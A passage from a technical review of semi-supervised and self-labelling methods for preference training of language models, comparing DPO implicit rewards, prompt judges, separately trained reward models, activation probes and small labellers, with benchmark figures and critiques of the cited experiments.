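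The test doesn't isolate that cause, because PairRM and the implicit reward also differ in their training data and in the kind of model that computes the score. If updating explained the difference, the other two self-labelling variants should have beaten PairRM too, since they also use the latest model. One only matched it on the length-controlled rate, and the other did worse. PairRM also still raised the score by three points in this round, so its labels were still useful. A cleaner test would measure PairRM's accuracy against gold labels on answers from successive rounds. Another would retrain one copy of a reward model on the new answers and compare it with a frozen copy.

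Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found no sign that a fixed scorer becomes less useful over successive rounds. They ran three rounds on a later version of Mistral-7B, with 4,000 prompts per round. Labels from Skywork-Reward-8B, an external reward model, raised the length-controlled win rate by about two points each round, from 10.18% to 15.91%. Labels from the model's own implicit reward brought it to 14.15%, so an external reward model can outperform self-labelling. The rounds were smaller than SPA's, so the answers may have drifted less, and Skywork-Reward may be a better scorer than PairRM.

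The better labeller can also depend on the benchmark. After three full rounds, SPA had a length-controlled win rate of 15.39%, compared with 11.87% for the PairRM loop. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives answers to two-part conversations a grade out of ten, the PairRM loop scored slightly higher, with 6.98 to SPA's 6.94.

### Asking the model for a score

Yuan and colleagues used a prompt instead of the implicit reward. The prompt shows the model a question and an answer and describes five points that the answer can earn one at a time. The points are for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, being useful, being clear and well organised, and showing expert knowledge. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then a total. Because the total varies between attempts, the loop averages three totals for each answer. If the best and worst answers to a prompt have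 the same average, the loop discards the pair.

This method needs no reference model or earlier DPO training, and users can specify different preferences in the prompt. But the prompt's wording has a large effect. Yuan and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed five quality levels as multiple-choice options. Before any training on judging examples, the model's rankings matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the additive prompt and 26.6% with the multiple-choice prompt. Random guessing would match about 50%, so the multiple-choice prompt probably produced many tied scores, which can't match a human ranking.

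The human data for this loop came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. For the 3,200 instruction examples, Yuan and colleagues took answers that people had ranked highest. The 1,630 judging examples also needed justifications and scores out of five, which the human data lacked, so an instruction-tuned model wrote them. Yuan and colleagues kept its output where the scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. They also discarded some examples with a score of four, because the model gave that score most often. Adding the judging examples did not harm the model's ordinary answers. When models trained with and without them were compared against each other, they won 30.5% and 30.9% of the comparisons, respectively.

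These counts omit help from other models. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had tuned on more than a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts. Claude 2's comparisons of successive checkpoints were used to decide when to stop training. Yuan and colleagues report that the model being trained can also write the prompts, so the method does not have to rely on Llama 2-Chat for them.

Kim and colleagues tested prompt judging with the same 2,000 seed labels that SPA used. They rewrote the seed pairs as questions with options A and B and fine-tuned a separate copy of the initial model to pick the better answer. To label a new pair, they compared the probabilities the copy gave to "A" and "B". After three rounds the length-controlled win rate was 9.28%, barely above the 9.03% from seed training alone. Labelling with the implicit reward, without softening, gave 14.41%. Building the judge from the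 latest model instead of the initial one made little difference (9.74% against 9.49% after two rounds). For a 7-billion-parameter model, then, 2,000 labels were much more useful for DPO training than for training a judge.

Model size probably explains much of the contrast between the results of Zhou and colleagues and those of Yuan and colleagues, whose model was ten times larger. Zhou and colleagues tested their models as prompt judges on RewardBench, a public set of pairs with known preferred answers. Mistral-7B was right about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, and its instruction-tuned version about 60%. The trained judge of Yuan and colleagues reached 78.7%, though on different pairs. A judge at chance level provides no useful training signal, and in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, three rounds of prompt judging barely changed Mistral-7B's length-controlled win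 rate, which went from 10.65% to 10.74%.

Zhou and colleagues also report that a model's prompt judgments and implicit rewards disagree on about half of all pairs, and they treat this as evidence that both may be unreliable. But the prompt judge alone could account for this rate, because if it guessed at random, it would disagree with any other judge half the time, however accurate the other judge was. Their accuracy measurements are more informative, and they show that the implicit reward is more accurate than the prompt judgments.

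Raw win rates can hide the failure of a prompt judge. With the instruction-tuned Mistral, Zhou and colleagues saw the raw rate rise from 16.14% to 28.44% over three rounds as the answers nearly doubled in length, while the length-controlled rate rose only from 23.52% to 24.01%. Yuan and colleagues published only raw rates on this benchmark, which rose from 9.94% to 20.44% as the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, human verdicts agreed with GPT-4's, but Yuan and colleagues did the judging themselves, and length can sway people too.

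### Picking the best and worst of sixteen answers

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DICE, which also labels with the implicit reward. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, and DICE pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Choosing extremes gives clearer contrasts than SPA's two random answers, but it amplifies any bias in the score. Chen and colleagues found that without a correction, the preferred answer averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one.

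The implicit reward can favour long answers even though it subtracts the reference, because the log-ratio is also a sum over tokens. If training has made each token of a certain style slightly more probable, an answer with twice as many such tokens gets twice the reward. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for length:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y)=\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\alpha\,|y|$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, $|y|$ is the number of characters, and $\alpha$ is the penalty per character. The value of $\alpha$ is found by a search that needs no labels or extra training. It scores the 16 answers with different penalties, picks the pairs again each time, and keeps the penalty that brings the average length difference closest to zero. For Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, this gave $\alpha=0.023$ and a difference of −21 characters. The right value depends on the scale of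 the rewards, so the search must be repeated for each new model.

The penalty had a large effect on Zephyr's length-controlled win rate, which started at 12.69%. One round of training on self-labelled pairs raised it to 13.32% without the penalty and to 18.88% with it. Doubling the penalty reduced the win rate to 14.40% and shortened the average answer to 876 characters.

Chen and colleagues also compared DICE with prompt judging, using the scoring prompt of Yuan and colleagues on the same starting models:

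| Starting model and labeller | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, prompt judging | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% |
| Zephyr, DICE | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% |
| Llama-3-8B with DPO, prompt judging | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% |
| Llama-3-8B with DPO, DICE | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% |

These length-controlled rates are higher for DICE in every round, but the implicit reward doesn't explain the whole difference. With no length penalty and only self-labelled pairs for training, it brought Zephyr to 13.32% after one round, below the prompt judge's 15.36%. The prompt judge had no length penalty, because the same search chose $\alpha=0$ for it. It was also at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues did not train it on judging examples. SPA beat its prompt judge without a length penalty, perhaps because its 300-token limit stopped answers from becoming very long.

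Further training on the original labelled pairs would have produced part of DICE's improvement on Llama-3. Two more rounds of DPO on those pairs, updating the reference model each time, reached 22.50%. DICE scored about five points higher than that baseline and about nine points higher than the starting model.

DICE uses the previous round's model as its reference model, which did worse in Kim and colleagues' test. But it mixes labelled pairs from UltraFeedback into the training data of every round. In the best runs, these pairs made up half of the data for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama-3. The change from one round's model to the next therefore still includes something learned from gold labels. SPA would lose this if it updated its reference model each round. Neither paper tests whether a fixed initial reference would improve DICE.

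Chen and colleagues also checked the labels directly on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same 60,000 pairs and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 other pairs. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the implicit reward's lead over the first reward model is fairly solid, but its lead over the second is less so. This is better evidence for having a model judge its own answers than a difference in final win rates, because it measures the labels themselves. However, it covers only one round and doesn't test whether an external scorer gets worse over time.

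### What each loop starts from

The published results are hard to compare because the loops begin with very different amounts of labelled data.

| Loop | Labelled data before the first round | How the model labels |
|---|---|---|
| SPA (Kim and colleagues) | 2,000 preference pairs | Implicit reward, initial model as reference |
| DICE (Chen and colleagues) | About 60,000 preference pairs, of which about 10,000 stay available for later rounds | Implicit reward with length penalty, previous model as reference |
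| Self-rewarding (Yuan and colleagues) | 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 judging examples | Prompt, score out of five |

All three also start from models trained on large amounts of text, and those used in SPA and DICE had already been instruction-tuned. Only the self-rewarding loop used human judgments. SPA and DICE used UltraFeedback labels, which come from GPT-4, although both papers describe them as human preferences.

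Unlike SPA, DICE starts with a model already trained on a large labelled dataset and shows that it can keep improving. This is useful to someone who already has such a dataset. Someone with a budget for 2,000 labels can't expect their model's implicit reward to be as accurate as Zephyr's, which was trained on 30 times as many. Chen and colleagues warn that the procedure can collapse if the initial DPO training produces a poor implicit reward.

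### When each way of judging suits

For models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with at least a couple of thousand seed pairs, the implicit reward is the better first choice. It beat prompt judging in experiments by Kim, Chen and Zhou and their colleagues. The seed size matters because it determines how much the labeller has learned. In SPA, two rounds raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points with about 500 seed pairs and by 7.2 points with 2,000. With 6,000, the gain was again about 7 points, but from a better starting model.

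Models that have already been tuned extensively may gain less. SPA raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 24.17% after seed training to 25.03%, and that of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 from 27.70% to 28.77%. Both gains are smaller than the benchmark's standard error of about 1.5 points at those scores.

An implicit reward should label answers from its own model, not from other models. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, includes the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B, an open model trained with DPO. This implicit reward picked the right answer in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for a separate reward model of the same size from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project. The gap was wide in all four areas tested: chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Some of the gap may be due to better training data for the Skywork model rather than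 to the use of an implicit reward.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies how the way a model computes its reward affects its accuracy on new data. Judging from the formula, one likely cause of poor accuracy is that the implicit reward adds up changes in the probability of particular tokens, so two answers with the same meaning but different wording can get quite different rewards. When the model labels its own samples, the wording is at least the kind it tends to produce.

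Prompt judging makes more sense for a large model that can follow a detailed scoring guide, or when the preferences are easier to write down than to collect. For example, a company that wants summaries to leave out personal names can put that rule in the prompt, whereas a model judging by implicit reward would have to learn it from preference pairs. The comparisons above used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer small models may well be better prompt judges, so it is worth measuring the judge again before ruling it out.

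Another option is to use both judges and train only on pairs where they agree. Zhou and colleagues did this with a Mistral-7B that had only been instruction-tuned, and added a training term that pushes the two judges towards the same confident verdict. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92% in three rounds. In the third round, removing the agreement requirement lowered the win rate by 2.5 points and removing the extra training term lowered it by 2.2, so other parts of the procedure, such as the use of several judging prompts and a correction for length, also contributed. Requiring agreement does not protect against a bias that both judges share, which is a real risk when they are the same model.

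Neither kind of self-judgment has worked well for mathematics. SPA lowered the MT-Bench score in mathematics and brought almost no gain in coding. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding methods have done poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. When a program can check the result, using the program is usually better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks sources of feedback from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom, and finds that demonstrated improvement follows that order. For code, this means running the tests before using the implicit reward.

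Both judges can be tested on the model's own answers before the first round, so the choice between them doesn't have to rest on other people's benchmarks. The seed-trained model can write pairs of answers to a few hundred prompts, and people can label them for the checking set that the loop needs anyway. Scoring both judges on those pairs takes minutes. With 450 pairs, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of 2.3 points, which is small enough to distinguish a useful judge from chance. If neither judge does clearly better than 50%, more rounds won't fix the labels, and they will have to come from a separate scorer.

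## Labelling new data with a separately trained scorer

A separate scorer is a model used only to label pairs. It can be as large as the language model being trained, a hundred times smaller, or a simple classifier that takes the language model's internal state as input. If it is trained on the same seed, it adds no information about people's preferences, but it may make better use of the seed than the language model does. It also often takes less compute to run.

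### Training, labelling, filtering and retraining

He and colleagues call their loop semi-supervised reward modelling, or SSRM. It needs a seed and a larger pool of unlabelled pairs.

1. Train a scorer on the seed.
2. For each pair in the pool, compute the probability that each answer is the better one. The likelier winner becomes the pseudo-label, and its probability is the confidence.
3. Keep the pairs with a confidence of at least 0.8.
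4. Train a new scorer on the seed and the kept pairs together.
5. Return to step 2 with the new scorer and label the whole pool again.

If the scorer is a reward model, the Bradley-Terry model gives its confidence in a label as the sigmoid of the gap between the two answers' scores. The cut-off of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of about 1.39. A pair with scores of 3.0 and 0.8 has a gap of 2.2 and a confidence of $\sigma(2.2)\approx 0.90$, so it enters the training set. A pair with scores of 1.5 and 1.0 has a gap of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.62, so it is left out. If the next scorer widens the second pair's gap to 1.5, its confidence rises to 0.82 and it is added. Rescoring can also remove a pair from the set or change its label.

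The two larger scorers that He and colleagues trained read the prompt and both answers together and predict the letter A or B, rather than giving each answer its own reward. The probability of the predicted letter is the confidence. Such a model can learn to favour whichever answer comes first, so He and colleagues randomise the order in the training data.

In SSRM's published pseudocode, each round continues training the previous scorer, but in the experiments each round started again from the original instruction-tuned model, because several passes over the same data tend to cause overfitting. Restarting also means that an early mistake can persist only through the labels, since none of the old scorer's parameters carry over.

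For the tests, He and colleagues combined eight public datasets into about 700,000 labelled pairs and hid most of the labels. Accuracy on RewardBench rose in every round:

| | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels in the seed | 175,000 | 43,750 |
| Seed only | 52.4% | 68.8% |
| After round 1 | 55.3% | 79.0% |
| After round 2 | 62.2% | 82.8% |
| After round 3 | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| Full annotation | 65.8% | 86.2% |

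The pseudo-labels closed about three quarters of the gap to full annotation for Gemma and almost nine tenths for Llama. He and colleagues also trained Llama on 175,000 gold labels without pseudo-labels, which gave 83.7%. So SSRM with 43,750 gold labels did as well as training on four times as many. At 67 cents each, the 131,000 labels saved would have cost about $88,000.

That fourfold reduction in labels depends on how much the model can still improve after training on the seed set. He et al. used the smaller seed set for Llama because 175,000 labels would have left only 2.5 points to gain. A team that already has that many labels can't expect SSRM to replace another half a million.

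Accuracy on individual categories also varied more than the averages show. Gemma's accuracy on reasoning pairs fell from 51.6% to 41.4% in round 1 and then rose to 68.1%, which accounts for nearly all of the average gain in round 2. On the benchmark's difficult chat pairs, it scored 36.0% after seed training and 35.7% after three rounds, well below the 50% expected from guessing. He and colleagues explain that ordinary chat pairs in the benchmark favour longer answers while difficult ones favour shorter answers, and that a small model struggles to learn both. Full annotation reached only 37.5% on the difficult pairs, so gold labels didn't correct the error either. Llama, which has more capacity, rose from 40.8% to 59.2% on these pairs.

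He and colleagues also applied SSRM to PairRM, the external reward model that Kim and colleagues used as a labeller. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters and received no gold labels beyond those in its original training. Three rounds on a different pool raised its average from 58.0% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from safety, where accuracy rose from 39.8% to 88.9%, while accuracy on difficult chat fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. He and colleagues suggest that the unlabelled data filled a gap in PairRM's safety training. But PairRM assigned the first round of labels, and it had been wrong on most of the benchmark's safety pairs. Its confident labels may have been much more accurate than its average ones, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

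A more accurate scorer produced a better language model. He et al. labelled the same data with two Gemma scorers, one trained on the seed alone and one after three rounds of SSRM, then used DPO to train an untuned Gemma-2B on each set of labels. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave the untuned model 1.41 out of ten, the model trained on the seed-only scorer's labels 1.76, and the model trained on the SSRM scorer's labels 2.29. All three scores are low, so the test shows the direction of the effect but little about its size in a good model.

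Computing costs little compared with labels. Training Llama-3-8B for one pass over the full dataset took 128 GPU hours on A6000 cards. Seed training and three rounds cover about 780,000 pairs, which takes roughly 143 GPU hours, plus the time to label the pool three times.

The size of the seed is a harder limit, since even the smaller seed has more than 20 times the 2,000 pairs that Kim and colleagues used. A scorer trained on too few labels may produce poor pseudo-labels and pass its errors on, as He and colleagues acknowledge, though they expect the confidence threshold to remove much of that risk.

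### Labelling single answers as good or bad

SSRM needs two answers to each prompt, but much existing data, including most instruction-tuning examples, has only one. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents SSPO, a method that labels each answer individually, as good if its reward is above a threshold and bad otherwise.

SSPO doesn't train a second model. It takes the reward from the language model in training:

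$$r_\theta(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, so the reward is the answer's average log-probability per token, times a constant. Dividing by length stops long answers from scoring low just because they have more tokens. SSPO therefore lies between self-labelling and a separate scorer, but its threshold would work with rewards from any model.

To set the threshold $\delta$, SSPO minimises the expected share of wrong labels:

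$$R(\delta)=P(\text{good})\,P(r<\delta\mid\text{good})+P(\text{bad})\,P(r>\delta\mid\text{bad})$$

The examples come from the seed, with preferred answers counting as good and rejected ones as bad. SSPO estimates the distribution of rewards in each group by placing a small bell curve on every observed reward and adding the curves. It then searches for the threshold with the lowest $R$. If good and bad answers were equally common, and their rewards were normally distributed with means of 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold would be 0.5 and 31% of the labels would be wrong.

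All of this happens during training, without separate rounds. At each step, SSPO:

1. draws a few seed pairs and a few unpaired answers;
2. computes their rewards and rescales them with a running mean and standard deviation;
3. estimates a threshold from the seed pairs and blends it with the running threshold, giving the new estimate a weight of 5%;
4. labels the unpaired answers;
5. updates the model on a weighted sum of the seed loss and the pseudo-label loss.

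The pseudo-label loss pushes the rewards of good answers further above the threshold and those of bad answers further below it. Because the model and the threshold both keep changing, an answer can be labelled good at one step and bad a few hundred steps later. Unlike SSRM, SSPO does not leave out doubtful answers.

Instead, it limits the damage from early mistakes by trusting the seed first. The seed loss has weight $\gamma_t$ at step $t$ and the pseudo-label loss has weight $1-\gamma_t$, where

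$$\gamma_t=\max\!\left(\frac{n_L}{n_L+n_U},\;e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

with $n_L$ seed pairs, $n_U$ unpaired answers and a decay rate $\lambda$. In the smallest general-purpose test, $n_L$ is 611 and $n_U$ is 20,786, so the seed's weight can fall from 1 to 0.029. At the decay rate of 0.001 that Lee and colleagues used for Mistral-7B, it halves after about 690 steps and reaches its minimum after about 3,560. Two passes over the data in batches of 64 take only about 670 updates. Anyone reimplementing the schedule should therefore check whether the code counts full updates or the smaller sub-batches that make them up, because the seed ends with half the weight in one case and almost none in the other.

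### What the separation theorem requires

Lee and colleagues support the threshold with a theorem. Let $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$ be the mean rewards of preferred and rejected answers, $s_w$ and $s_l$ their spreads, and $\alpha$ an acceptable chance of failure. The theorem assumes that the rewards within each group are independent and that extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve. Suppose there are distances $t_1,t_2\ge 0$ such that

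$$n_L\left(e^{-t_1^2/2s_l^2}+e^{-t_2^2/2s_w^2}\right)\le\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_l+t_1=\mu_w-t_2$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the threshold $\delta^*=\mu_l+t_1$ lies above the reward of every rejected answer in the seed and below the reward of every preferred one. The proof bounds the probability that each reward is far enough from its mean to cross the threshold, then sums these probabilities over all the answers.

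With 611 pairs, a 5% chance of failure and equal spreads $s$, the condition becomes

$$2\times 611\times e^{-t^2/2s^2}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad t\ge s\sqrt{2\ln 24{,}440}\approx 4.5\,s$$

The two means must therefore lie about nine spreads apart. By comparison, if a scorer picks the preferred answer in 70% of pairs and its rewards follow two independent bell curves of equal spread, the means are only 0.74 spreads apart. The best threshold then mislabels about 36% of single answers. A scorer that met the theorem's condition would almost never get a pair wrong, so there would be no need to improve it with more data.

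More seed data makes the condition harder to meet, because the threshold must classify every seed answer correctly. With 6,113 pairs, the means must be ten spreads apart. The theorem also covers only the seed data, on which the model is being trained, and not the unpaired answers that SSPO has to label. It makes using a threshold plausible, but it doesn't explain why SSPO works when rewards overlap.

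Lee and colleagues' simplest experiment leaves the same question open. They gave GPT-2-small lists of ten random words, with the shortest word preferred to the longest, and added 1,000 unpaired examples. With 10 seed pairs, SSPO was 84.1% accurate and DPO was 74.3% accurate. They then swapped half of the seed labels, which leaves the seed with no net information about which word is preferred. With 10 pairs, SSPO still scored 75.7%, against 57.1% for DPO. Something other than the seed must have produced that lead, perhaps the unpaired examples or the settings they tuned separately for each case.

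A comparison on real conversations suggests that the extra answers matter more than their labels. With 611 seed pairs, SSPO brought Mistral-7B to a length-controlled win rate of 26.7%, but using DPO on the same pairs and training the model to imitate every unpaired answer reached 26.5%.

### Making scores comparable across prompts and users

A single threshold works only if a given reward indicates the same quality for every prompt. Training on pairs doesn't ensure this, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two prompts. The preferred and rejected answers have rewards of 101 and 100 for the first prompt, and 1 and 0 for the second. The scorer ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 50 labels both answers to the first prompt good and both answers to the second bad.

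PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls the average reward of each labelled pair towards zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{r^{+}+r^{-}}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

where $r^+$ is the preferred answer's reward and $r^-$ the other's. In the example, both pairs would end up at 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of zero would separate them.

The drawback of centring is that it treats every labelled pair as one good answer and one bad one. If both answers to a prompt are excellent, the rejected one still gets a negative reward and becomes an example of a bad answer. SSPO's threshold depends on the same assumption. The gold labels record only which answer is better, so any method that labels single answers has to add an assumption about what counts as good.

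PerSPL goes on to fit the labels to individual users, who may have supplied only a dozen or so comparisons each. The same unpaired answer can be good for a user who likes brevity and bad for one who wants detail. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a personalised reward model on all users' labelled pairs, with the centring penalty.
2. For each user, fit a curve that maps a reward to the probability that the user would prefer an answer with that reward. The curve may rise or stay level but never fall.
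3. Apply each user's curve to a shared pool of answers. Label an answer good if the probability is above a cut-off $\tau$ and bad if it is below $1-\tau$. Otherwise leave it out for that user.
4. Start a new reward model from random parameters and train it on the gold labels and these pseudo-labels.
5. Replace every pseudo-label using the new model and repeat.

The reward model here is a few linear functions of a fixed 4,096-number representation of each answer, and each user has a set of weights for combining them. Because the model is small, retraining it from scratch takes little compute.

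Xu and colleagues compared PerSPL with seven other reward models on four datasets, two of which contain real users' preferences. PerSPL had the highest average accuracy in every setting. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous chatbots, it had 25 labelled pairs for each user in the main training and 12 for each new user. It correctly predicted 83.0% of the training users' preferences and 81.0% of the new users', compared with 81.3% and 78.4% for LoRe, the best alternative. On Reddit summaries, with 100 labelled examples per user, its accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 70.0% for the best alternative.

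LoRe is the most informative comparison because it uses the same kind of reward model without the pool or the centring. For users in the main training, PerSPL's lead over LoRe ranged from about one point on simulated users to more than five on Reddit. Xu and colleagues repeated each run five times, and most of their uncertainty intervals exclude zero, though intervals based on five runs are probably too narrow. They left out SSRM, SSPO and Kim and colleagues' method because none of these distinguishes between users. The results measure only how well the reward model predicts choices, not how well a language model trained on its labels performs.

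### A classifier on the model's activations

A dataset of 500 labelled pairs is small for training a full reward model. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) instead train a linear probe on the language model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. For each labelled pair, they run the model on the prompt with each answer and record the activations at the last token from three layers near the middle. The probe, a weighted sum passed through the logistic function, learns to give preferred answers a high value and rejected ones a low value.

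They label each new pair by marking the answer with the higher probe value as preferred. They label up to 50,000 pairs once and then train the language model on all of them. Fitting the probe takes less than a minute on one GPU. Labelling adds about 70% to preference training time, but reusing the same pass through the model for labelling and training could save most of that extra time.

The probe can find a preference that the model doesn't express when prompted. Galatolo and Beloucif asked instruction-tuned models to judge pairs from three datasets and compared their choices with the gold labels:

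| Judge | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, prompted | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, probe on 500 labels | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, prompted | 51.2% | 85.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B, prompted | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

The 0.6-billion-parameter model performed at chance when prompted, and an automatic search for a better prompt changed its accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. A probe on its activations did clearly better on all three datasets. However, the 14-billion-parameter model used no labels and still beat the small model's probe by a wide margin on Nectar and UltraFeedback.

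The results on HH-RLHF are harder to interpret. Even the largest judge scored below 50%, while Galatolo and Beloucif's probes reached 57% to 62%. They point out that human annotators agree with each other on only about 63% of these pairs, so the probes may be close to the best possible result. But in the RLTHF experiments, GPT-4o matched 74.7% of the labels in a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, so prompted judges do not always do poorly on this dataset.

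Galatolo and Beloucif also fine-tuned a classifier on the same 500 labels. Fine-tuning changes many more parameters than a probe has. The classifier did better than the probe on Nectar, with 85.5%, but worse on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Trying both would be sensible, since neither takes long to train.

The main equal-budget test compared two copies of each of five models. One copy was trained with DPO directly on 500 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, and the other on 50,000 pairs labelled by a probe that had been trained on the same 500. A language model judged 500 pairs of answers. For Qwen 3 14B, the copy trained on the probe's labels won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%. For Llama 3.2 3B, it won 41.2% and lost 30.2%. For the other three models, the difference between the two copies was within about one standard error.

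Part of that gain probably came from training on 50,000 pairs, whatever their labels. Galatolo and Beloucif also trained models on randomly labelled pairs, a control that Kim and colleagues' comparison of labellers lacked. On HH-RLHF with DPO, models trained on probe labels beat those trained on random labels in four of five cases, but by at most seven percentage points, and by only five for the 14B model. In a small human evaluation, however, DPO with probe labels clearly beat DPO with random labels. On Nectar, where probe labels are more accurate, all five models did better with probe labels than with random ones in the automatic evaluation, by as much as 29 points for the 3B model.

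The random-label runs also cast doubt on the paper's strongest claims. Some of its best results against 50,000 gold labels come from IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers. On HH-RLHF, for example, the 14B model trained with IPO on probe labels won 84.6% of comparisons with its counterpart trained on gold labels. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on probe labels lost to those trained on random labels in all ten cases. The wins over gold labels may therefore reflect unstable training more than good pseudo-labels.

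The DPO results give a more believable estimate of how many labels the probe saves. Galatolo and Beloucif kept the probe at 500 labels and trained models directly on increasing numbers of gold labels. For four of the five models, the directly trained version overtook the probe-labelled one between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, a label multiplier of two to five on HH-RLHF. For Gemma 3 4B, the directly trained version was already ahead at 1,000 labels, so the multiplier is below two. Both figures are far below the 50 to 100 in the paper's headline comparison. Galatolo and Beloucif consider the 1,000 to 2,500 range a conservative estimate because DPO handles wrong labels worse than the other training methods they tested.

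The probe may be most useful for preferences that differ from the ones a model has already learned. In PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, a pretrained Llama model's activations differed between preferred and rejected answers, but much of that difference disappeared after instruction tuning and preference training. Someone collecting labels from an under-represented group thus has reason to try the probe on the base model's activations as well as the tuned model's. The evidence that this leads to better answers is still limited, because Galatolo and Beloucif measured the results on PRISM by similarity to existing answers and did not collect judgments from the people concerned.

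### A small model that labels for a larger one

With tens of thousands of gold labels, the scorer can be a complete but very small language model. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) replace the last layer of a 125- or 500-million-parameter model so that it outputs a single reward. They train it with the Bradley-Terry loss on 30% of a dataset and use it to label the other 70%. They then train a larger model on those pseudo-labels.

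In a preliminary test, they kept only the small model's most confident labels. Training on the top 30% gave better results than training on human labels for all of the pairs. But the best cut-off varied between datasets, so the full method gives each pair a weight instead:

$$C=2\,\big(\sigma(r^+-r^-)-0.5\big)$$

The pair with a reward gap of 2.2 gets a weight of 0.80, and the pair with a gap of 0.5 gets 0.24. SSRM would drop the second pair, but weighting keeps it with about a third as much influence as the first. On the combined HH-RLHF data, weighting beat the better of two cut-offs by 1.7 points for one pair of models and 3.9 for another.

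The results are reported as gold reward accuracy, the share of prompts on which an independent reward model scores the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's. With a 500-million-parameter Qwen model as the labeller and a 7-billion-parameter one as the student, weighted pseudo-labels reached 75.2% on HH-RLHF, against 72.7% for full annotation. On Reddit summaries, they reached 64.4% against 63.4%. With smaller models from the OPT family, pseudo-labels did better than full annotation on summaries but two points worse on HH-RLHF.

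Two features of the experiment weaken this result. Afzali and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. They also first trained the student to imitate the preferred answers, which were chosen by people in one case and by the small model in the other. If the evaluation compares each student with its own starting point, a worse starting point makes improvement easier. Comparing the final models with each other would avoid this problem.

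The seed is also large, since 30% of HH-RLHF is about 51,000 labels. With these, the small labellers agreed with people on 63% to 64% of new pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif's probes did almost as well with 500 labels, although the two experiments used different models.

Afzali and colleagues also compared ways of turning a small model into a labeller. The version with a reward output averaged 64.8% accuracy, while the same models trained with DPO averaged 53.8%. The DPO version labelled pairs by comparing the probabilities of the two answers without subtracting those of a reference model, a method that was the weakest form of self-labelling in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The comparison therefore shows that a trained reward output beats raw probabilities, but not that it beats DPO's implicit reward, which includes the reference model.

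### When a separate scorer is the better choice

The methods differ most in how many gold labels they need and in how often they revise the pseudo-labels.

| Method | Gold labels in the main tests | What it labels | When labels change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRM | 43,750 or 175,000 | Existing pairs | Every round |
| SSPO | 611 or 6,113 on general conversation | Single answers | Every training step |
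| Activation probe | 500 | Existing pairs | Never, one pass |
| Small labeller with weights | About 51,000 on HH-RLHF | Existing pairs | Never, one pass |
| PerSPL | 25 to 150 per user in the main training, on real users | Single answers | Every round |

A language model of around one billion parameters or less is unlikely to judge its own answers well when prompted, so it is safer to start with a probe or a small reward model. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters can use the implicit reward, as Kim and colleagues' results show. A model of 14 billion or more may judge well from a prompt alone if the target preferences are widely shared, as the results on Nectar and UltraFeedback suggest. If the preferences are unusual, it needs labels from the people who hold them.

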